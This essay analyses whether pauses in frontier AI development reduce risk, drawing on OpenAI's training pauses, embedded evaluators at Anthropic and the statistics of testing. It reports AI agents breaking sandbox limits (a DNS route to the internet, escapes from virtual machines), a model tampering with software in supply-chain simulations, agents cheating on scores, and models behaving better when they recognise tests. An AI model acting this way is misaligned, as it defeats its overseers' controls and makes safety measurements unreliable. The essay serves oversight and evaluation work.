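A delay can postpone a danger without reducing it. Suppose a model that can shut down hospital computers arrives in June instead of April. If nobody has improved the model's safeguards or the hospitals' defences in the meantime, patients face the same risk two months later. Risk falls if people use the extra time to build better safeguards, understand the models or strengthen society's defences, and finish before the dangerous capability arrives.

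An evaluator should compare risk at the same level of capability instead of on the same date. After a slowdown, models on any given date are weaker than they would have been, so a comparison by date would credit the policy with reducing risk even if it had only postponed the harm.

### From extra time to less harm

For a delay to reduce risk, the time gained has to lead to additional safety work, that work has to improve safeguards, and the better safeguards have to prevent harm. Each step needs evidence, because if any of them fails, the risk stays the same.

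For the first step, an evaluator needs records of what staff and computers did during the delay and what the company had planned for them. Anthropic has disclosed some of this. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the engineers Anthropic moved to safety work came mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, running models, and reinforcement learning, the part of later training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Anthropic is also revising its training tasks and data, and now requires especially sensitive models to run on computers with tightly restricted access. Only the work added because of the delay counts, and outsiders don't know how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway.

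The second step requires evidence that the work made a difference. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were and how many remain. A company can estimate how many remain by having two groups search separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ problems, with m in common, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. For example, if the groups found 100 and 80 problems, with 40 in common, the total would be about 200, of which about 60 would still be undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, since both groups tend to find the problems that are easy to spot.

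The third step depends partly on people outside the company. Attackers who cannot use one model may switch to another, so blocking the better model prevents little harm if an open-weight model is nearly as useful to them. Defenders also need time to install fixes. While testing its own systems, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's computers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. A delay reduces this kind of risk only if the fixed version reaches users before attackers have a model that can find the flaw.

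### A simple model

Let p₀ be the chance that reaching some capability level leads to a catastrophe, and r the share of the remaining risk that each additional year of safety work removes. After T additional years, the chance is

p = p₀ × (1 − r)^T

If, for illustration, p₀ is 5% and r is one fifth, one additional year would lower the chance of a catastrophe to 4%, and six weeks would lower it to about 4.87%. The six weeks would therefore have about a 1 in 800 chance of averting a catastrophe.

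T is the time gained, which can be shorter than the announced delay. If the company makes up two of the six weeks, T is four weeks and the chance falls only to 4.91%. A 14-day waiting period that delays the next model by two days lowers the chance to 4.99%.

Nobody has measured r, so an evaluator should try a wide range. These illustrative results all start from a 5% chance:

| Share of risk removed by each year of safety work | After six weeks | After one year | After two years |
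|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.97% | 4.75% | 4.51% |
| 20% | 4.87% | 4% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.62% | 2.5% | 1.25% |

Doubling the starting chance doubles every figure. Amodei objects to the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks developers and governments can make the risk very small. In the model's terms, he believes r is large, while many of his critics think it is close to zero for the methods companies now use.

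Under the same model, moving staff could reduce risk more than the delay. If the transfers let Anthropic do safety work one and a half times as fast for a year, it would gain the equivalent of half a year's work. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 4.47%, a drop about four times as large as the one from six weeks of delay.

A delay could also raise the risk if a less careful developer gets ahead. Suppose such a developer has a 20% chance of reaching the capability first and an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, compared with 5% if a more careful developer is first. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 8%, or 5.6%. If a six-week delay raised the less careful developer's chance of being first to just over 23%, it would cancel the delay's whole benefit.

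### Choosing indicators

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly. Whether the chance of a catastrophe is 5% or 4%, it probably won't happen, so its absence is almost no evidence of which figure was right. Evaluators need indicators that change more often, and different ones for each kind of harm.

| Risk | Safeguards in place | Test results | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Filters for dangerous requests; repairs to widely used software | How often testers posing as attackers get useful help | Attacks in which a model helped, and the damage they did |
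| Biological misuse | Filters for dangerous requests; checks on orders of synthetic DNA | How much further novices get with a model than without one | Confirmed attempts to use a model to make a weapon |
| Loss of control | Isolated training environments; monitors that can stop a run | How often agents exceed their permissions, and how quickly staff stop them | Unauthorised actions per million hours of agent work |

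Measures of effort, such as staff moved to safety work or money spent on it, are the weakest evidence that a delay reduced risk, because a hundred engineers can spend six weeks on a safeguard that fails. These measures are more useful for ruling out a claim of lower risk, since a company that did no additional safety work during a delay probably didn't make its models safer.

Safeguards already in use are better evidence, particularly if they are expensive to run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute spent on running the model where it is monitored. A company is unlikely to pay that much for monitors it doesn't use, but the expense doesn't show how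 often they miss something.

Test results are more informative, provided the testers try hard to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks in tests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to give forbidden help). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, by a factor of almost five. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, not counting OpenAI's other safeguards.

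Astra is also much more dangerous than Sol when jailbroken. It is the first model OpenAI has classed as having "Critical" cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If a successful jailbreak of Astra caused more than five times as much damage as one of Sol, expected harm would have risen despite the better refusal rate.

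Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but the number discovered depends on how hard people look. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a broad review that began with the Hugging Face incident. A company that had not done such a review would have reported fewer. To compare periods fairly, an evaluator should run the same monitor over logs from before and after the policy began.

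There will probably be too few incidents of biological misuse to show a trend, so an evaluator has to judge this risk mostly from safeguards and tests. In one useful test, evaluators assign some novices to work with a model and others without it, then compare how far they get with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. A careful trial may take longer than a six-week delay. Companies may also publish little about this risk even when they publish a lot about others. *Path to Astra* gives detailed results for cyber misuse and loss of control but none for biology.

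Which indicators matter most depends on the policy. A release hold mainly affects misuse by customers. A waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one, so an evaluator should look for problems they found in that time. A compute cap doesn't require anyone to do safety work, so records of that work matter more. Under a safeguard condition, an evaluator needs tests other than the ones developers must pass.

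### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and what happened between the pauses is probably the best available evidence on whether a short delay makes AI safer.

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and let each type of work resume once it met new rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Meanwhile, its engineers isolated the training environments more strictly and extended the monitoring. OpenAI wrote that it had designed the new network controls so that a single compromised service could not give a model unauthorised access to the internet.

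Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of an agent in training that got past its internet restrictions on 20 September through a single misconfigured service. The agent had to find information about a person who had written a blog post. When its searches failed, it guessed that the task came from a public test, found a copy of that test in its offline version of the web, and looked there for the answer. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but a web proxy blocked the request.

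The agent then found that the environment's DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses, could reach the internet. It used this route to ask the chatbot for the capital of France and, when that worked, sent 18 more questions. In four of them, it asked how to get more access to the web.

Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had that priority, they took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

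OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe enough to run, assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected this, but the detection did not lead to a prompt stop.

The company then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to other incidents, but OpenAI attributes it to the DNS gap. Training resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this was 11 days after the pause began.

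During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environments. After July it had kept some network connections to services for logging, authentication and performance measurement. OpenAI admits in a post quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. The agents found no route they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). But they escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate an agent from the computer it runs on.

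All this shows that the first pause left serious gaps. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the earlier upgrades had "proved insufficient". The first pause may still have achieved something. The September agent exchanged messages with a chatbot, whereas the July models broke into another company. One safeguard blocked the September agent's direct request, and another detected the route it found instead. But the two incidents involved different tasks, so the first pause may have had nothing to do with the difference in severity.

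Counting escapes doesn't help much either. Suppose OpenAI's agents did the same amount of work before and after the first pause, and two escaped in all. One escape before the pause and one after would be only 1.8 times as likely if the pause changed nothing as if it cut the escape rate by 80%. OpenAI might also have missed a similar escape in June, before it extended its monitoring.

OpenAI's tests of Astra look more encouraging. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident and gave its models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But a model with no failures in 100 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, and it might behave differently if it didn't recognise the situation as a test.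 OpenAI also attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, so the improvement can't all be due to the pause.

OpenAI could separate these causes by testing versions of the model from before and after the pause, each with both the old and the new safeguards. Comparing the versions would measure the effect of the alignment training, and comparing the safeguards would measure the effect of the engineering work. The evaluator would still have to ask whether OpenAI could have done that work without pausing. It probably could have done much of it, but the models would meanwhile have kept training in environments with known weaknesses.

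The second pause is stronger evidence that time can be useful, because OpenAI found specific ways out and says it closed them before restarting. However, outsiders have not confirmed all its repairs. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they reported in October. Progress with one model also does not guarantee progress with the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

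### Whether safety research needs stronger models

The main objection to using a slowdown for safety research is that the research may need stronger models. *The Checklist*, an older essay on Anthropic's plans, argued that its safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". If this is right, delaying the next model also delays the research that would make it safe. The problem is worst under a compute cap or a delay in pretraining, and smaller under a waiting period because it exempts safety work.

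The best evidence on this comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work with Anthropic. The team asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten known problems in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way of retraining the model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

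A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8, where the maximum is 1, would have achieved half the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the improvements across tests with a geometric mean, so failing to improve on one test gave a method an overall score of zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the agents' best-scoring method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods selected from the top scorers still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

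The agents also did better than people, though the comparison favoured them. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not revise it after seeing results. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

In the experiment most relevant to the objection, a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that developers can use the models they already have to make the next one safer. But the two models may have been about equally capable, since Sonnet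 5 scored 156 on Epoch's index and the Opus version 158.

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that existing tests can measure. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models, or only after an agent has worked for days, which would make experiments much slower. The agents in their study also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. The cheating did not affect the reported methods, but a more determined agent could be harder to catch.

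A more basic problem is that researchers may not recognise bad safety work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so even honest AI agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then go ahead with false confidence, and might be in more danger than if they had known the problem was unsolved.

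Even if stronger models do better safety research, building them sooner isn't necessarily safer. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of both safety research and capability research. A dangerous capability then arrives in half the time, and researchers have done no more safety work by then than they would have without the new model. The argument for building sooner works only if stronger models speed up safety research more than capability research. Chen and colleagues worry that they will speed up capability research more, because it usually gets quicker feedback.

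Amodei replies that researchers already have plenty to study. He compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". OpenAI's experience partly supports him. The company turned the Hugging Face incident into a new test and used existing models to find weaknesses in its training environments. The objection therefore looks weak for problems that current models already have, but it is stronger for problems that nobody has seen yet.

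### Whether weeks or months are enough

Some critics accept that more time can be useful but think the proposals provide far too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban on superintelligent AI, says that people racing towards a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that adding more people would not speed up, because each step depends on the last.

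Amodei's case for greatly reducing the danger depends on an extra year or two, and he does not claim that six weeks would achieve much. If two years of safety work would halve the risk at a steady rate, each year would remove about 29% of the remaining risk, and six weeks would lower a 5% risk to 4.8%. To halve the risk in six weeks, safety work would have to be fast enough to remove 99.75% of it in a year.

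If the forum post's suggestion is right, even a delay of a year or two may not help. For example, if a solution takes at least ten years and the dangerous capability is two years away, an extra year leaves the problem unsolved when the capability arrives. In the simple model, every additional week removes some of the risk, so the model is misleading in this case.

A delay probably reduces some risks more than others. Security engineers can find a hole, close it and check the repair within days, as OpenAI did during its 11-day pause, so a short delay may somewhat reduce the risk of cyberattacks and escapes by current models. There is no similar evidence that a few weeks would help researchers control a system much more intelligent than they are. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build such systems safely.

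In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so having regulators approve models case by case could become "safety-washing". Anthropic will face a similar problem in January, when it must decide whether its safety work justifies starting the postponed training run. If it first publishes what results it requires, outsiders will have some way to tell whether it started because the work was good enough or because the six weeks were over.

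## Having the results checked independently

Even if Anthropic publishes in advance what would justify ending its delay, outsiders have to trust its account of the results unless someone else can check them. The checker would need to verify separately that the developer waited, that the promised safeguards exist and work, and that risk fell. Separate checks are needed because a company could wait the full 90 days with safeguards that don't work, or install effective ones without waiting.

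### What a checker needs

| Claim | Records | Access | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer waited | A training schedule dated before the policy; logs of which jobs used which model | Computing logs; private interviews with staff | Compare the logs with chip counts and power use; read a sample of exempt jobs |
| The safeguards exist and work | Specifications; a list of the systems that monitors cover; past alerts and responses | The working safeguards and their code | Try to defeat them; look for systems that no monitor covers |
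| Risk fell | Results for older and newer models, including bad ones; incident logs | Both versions of the model, with and without filters | Give both versions the same tests, some of them secret |

To verify that a developer observed a waiting period, an inspector needs to know which model every job used and for what purpose. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs on a new model during the wait and labels them all as safety research, which is exempt. An inspector who reads 300 at random and finds no false labels can be 95% confident that fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 are false. If the developer mislabelled only ten, the inspector would have to read about 2,600 for a 95% chance of finding one. Ten large jobs could contribute more to the next model than a thousand small ones, so it makes sense to read all the largest jobs first and sample the rest.

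To check a compute cap, an auditor needs a complete list of the developer's chips, including rented ones, because logs from known data centres don't cover work done elsewhere. A release hold is the easiest policy to check, since anyone can try to buy the model.

Under a safeguard condition, people may disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. After reading her colleagues' November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (quoted by Mowshowitz). If only the developer can decide when it has crossed a threshold, it also decides when its obligations begin.

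Outsiders can already establish some of these facts. For example, The Indian Express reports that METR published the months when Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training.

To test safeguards, a checker has to attack the real system. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. One was the pilot review of OpenAI's monitors, done with Redwood Research. In the other, a METR staff member tested part of Anthropic's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities.

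Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development, and would also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but the September escape at OpenAI supports the argument. Monitoring caught the agent, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and testing the model alone could not have revealed that weakness.

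Whether risk fell is more a matter of judgement. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Exposing these weaknesses required a reviewer who understood such surveys and was free to disagree in public, and more access would not have fixed the argument.

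Some risks get less outside scrutiny than others. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1, although its own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence.

### Embedded evaluators since October

Embedded evaluators are meant to have most of this access. In his September essay, Amodei wanted them to verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman promised to admit them to OpenAI too.

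At the end of that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. However, РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* notes that the accord has no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews, so a company could probably comply by commissioning a narrow one.

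The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who would control the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

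*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust evaluators' findings if the evaluators lack privacy from the developer. A developer that sees which tests a team is preparing could train its next model to pass them, making the results less reliable.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October gave evaluators more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly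 whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six evaluators work in isolation, even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects secrets but leaves fewer people who can check the team's reasoning. Anthropic says it will usually try to share details of the architecture when there is a strong reason to. Those details could matter because a model's reasoning is easier to follow if the model reasons in words.

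Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic says it may relax this requirement after the review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they interview. Apollo will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. METR's study will be narrower than the kind it proposed in October. Goodfire will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor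 training and improve alignment. That may be useful, but Goodfire would then be assessing work it had helped to do. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more favourable. He thinks OpenAI picked credible partners and plausibly met its commitments under the accord, though not Altman's earlier promise.

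Redactions can still make a well-informed review hard to check. METR's November study of Anthropic's pace began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason in a debate about slowing down, but the redactions mean the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

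In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR was able to state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In its March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) also assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's reasons. Evaluators should include both kinds of statement in every report.

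### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the checker

A checker's independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it, who decides what it may publish and who can dismiss it. Bank examiners are the usual comparison because regulators station them permanently inside the largest banks.

| | METR at Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Anthropic | The British government | The regulator |
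| Who pays | METR's donors | Taxpayers | The regulator, which can charge banks fees |
| Who controls publication | METR, apart from redactions | The institute, within its agreements with developers | The regulator, which keeps examination reports confidential |
| Who can end the access | Anthropic | The developer, where access is voluntary | The regulator |

METR does best on pay and publication. It accepts no compensation for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need AI companies' money. But Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement.

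Anthropic also uses Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic announced a commercial partnership in December 2025. Anthropic itself says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, so Accenture should disclose how much business it gets from the partnership. The partnership doesn't mean that Faculty will be lenient.

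There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with auditors who measured pollution from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were much less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories they audited polluted less.

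Research on banks gives mixed evidence on whether supervisors grow too close to the firms they oversee. A 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks before the financial crisis. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of American regulators and found that moves both into and out of regulation rose when enforcement was strict. This fits poorly with the idea that regulators go easy on banks in exchange for jobs, and better with the idea that banks value people who understand complicated rules.

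Supervision also seems to work. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks that received more attention from supervisors with similar banks that received less. The closely supervised banks had safer loans and were no less profitable.

AI evaluators have fewer people for the amount of work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasts this with the rotating teams of examiners at large banks. METR had the same problem when it and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident. Their three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

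In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues more broadly against letting the industry police itself. He points out that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and that banks face heavy fines. Without that power, he expects companies to capture their monitors. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid similar salaries by people invested in Anthropic are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. He would rather have the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law and hold companies liable.

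METR's record partly addresses this concern. It takes no fees, whereas Andersen earned large sums from Enron for both auditing and consulting. It has also contradicted Anthropic in public. It criticised the February risk report, and in November it wrote that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Amodei can reply that he, too, wants legal requirements, since he writes in his second essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

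These replies don't give evaluators power over a company's decisions. METR can publish its disagreements, but it cannot make Anthropic delay a model. Bank examiners have legal power but little freedom to tell the public what they find. A law could combine these strengths by letting evaluators publish and requiring a regulator to respond.

Government institutes do not need developers' money, but they may rely on developers for access to models. They also answer to ministers who may want the national industry to beat foreign competitors. If auditors are licensed instead, a regulator can withdraw a bad auditor's licence, but developers may still choose the most lenient of the licensed auditors.

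State legislators have considered outside audits in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, giving certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. That defence would give developers good reason to seek out a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. Designating certifiers or registering auditors would not achieve what the Gujarat experiment did unless someone other than the developer also chose the auditor.

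### Whether anyone can audit Anthropic's delay

Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they have not seen the November schedule and will not see training begin in January, and because Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It makes the same complaint about the 14-day waiting period. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt, but does not say that anyone is checking the wait or publishing a log.

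This is a fair description of the public evidence, but someone may still be able to audit the delay. Planning a large training run produces records long before the run starts, such as chip reservations, budgets and messages between teams. METR's embedded staff might be able to see these records, and could publish a short statement on whether they show a planned November start and when Anthropic changed the date.

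For future delays, a company could lodge its schedule with an auditor in advance or publish a cryptographic hash of the schedule, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The schedule would stay secret until an auditor needed it. But a company could still write an unrealistically early schedule to get credit for a delay, so the auditor would have to compare the schedule with its purchases and staffing plans.

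The share prospectus of 26 October is the best public evidence. According to Tech Trenches, it said the delay was meant to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. The same section, on risks to investors, warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The company had therefore decided on a delay at least five weeks before Amodei's essay. But the essay gives better alignment as a second purpose, and an auditor could ask whether that was part of the original decision.

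Legal liability makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement of an important fact in the registration document for a share offering. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it believed the statement was true. Investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5 over false statements made after a listing, but then they have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

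This protection has limits. The prospectus says "more than a month", which fits a five-week delay as well as a six-week one, and it does not give the original date. Investors also need to have lost money to have a claim. If Anthropic had secretly trained the model on schedule, it might have had a better product sooner, and shareholders would have had little to sue over. Securities law protects people who buy shares, whose interests may differ from those of people worried about AI.

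### How much testing can prove

Even a fully independent checker can't prove that a rare failure will never happen. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. After 3,000, it could be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a company whose agents did a million tasks a day.

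It takes even more trials to show that a low rate has fallen slightly. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the checker an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A checker needs about 6,700 trials in each group to tell a 5% failure rate from a 4% one, and more than 400,000 in each to tell 5% from 4.87%, the illustrative effect of six weeks of safety work. These figures apply to failures that a checker can safely provoke in a test, so nobody can measure the chance of a real catastrophe this way.

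The trials are rarely independent, either. Suppose a checker runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,000 runs then contain about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93

independent ones. If none failed, the upper limit would be about 3%, instead of the 0.3% that the number of runs suggests. More scenarios would help much more than more repetitions.

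Large differences are much easier to detect. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute. In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra tampered with software that other people install, without being asked. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A checker would need only about 40 independent runs of each model to detect a gap that size.

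OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, because Sol often attempted attacks and Astra never did. Both results may be correct, since the scenarios differed and OpenAI counted attempted attacks, while the institute counted completed ones, which more capable models are better at. But someone who saw only OpenAI's results would have thought Astra was much safer in this respect.

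The institute's rates are useful because someone other than OpenAI measured them, but they are not estimates of catastrophic risk. To estimate that risk, an evaluator would also need three figures that nobody has measured: how often agents get such an opportunity, how often safeguards fail to stop them, and how often a successful attack causes a catastrophe. If those figures were, for example, 1 in 10,000 tasks, 5% and 1 in 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe per task would be about 1.5 in a billion. The institute's two rates also describe different models, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of a slowdown.

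### False results

Models can behave better because they recognise a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported in 2025 that the model openly showed it recognised a test about 13% of the time, and it may have recognised more tests without saying so. If a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests, always behaves well in those, and fails at rate *p* in the rest, testers will measure a failure rate of *p* × (1 − *a*). If it recognised 90% of its tests, a measured failure rate of 1% would mean a real failure rate of 10%.

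To check whether a model behaved better because it recognised tests, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside it that seemed to represent that recognition. Bad behaviour increased in some cases, but the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier ones, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. Outside evaluators can do this experiment only if they have access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary customers lack.

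Developers can also improve an indicator without reducing the danger. A model that refuses every question about computer security will do well on a test of whether it refuses to help with cyberattacks, but it will be useless to people repairing their systems. A checker should therefore include harmless requests in the same test.

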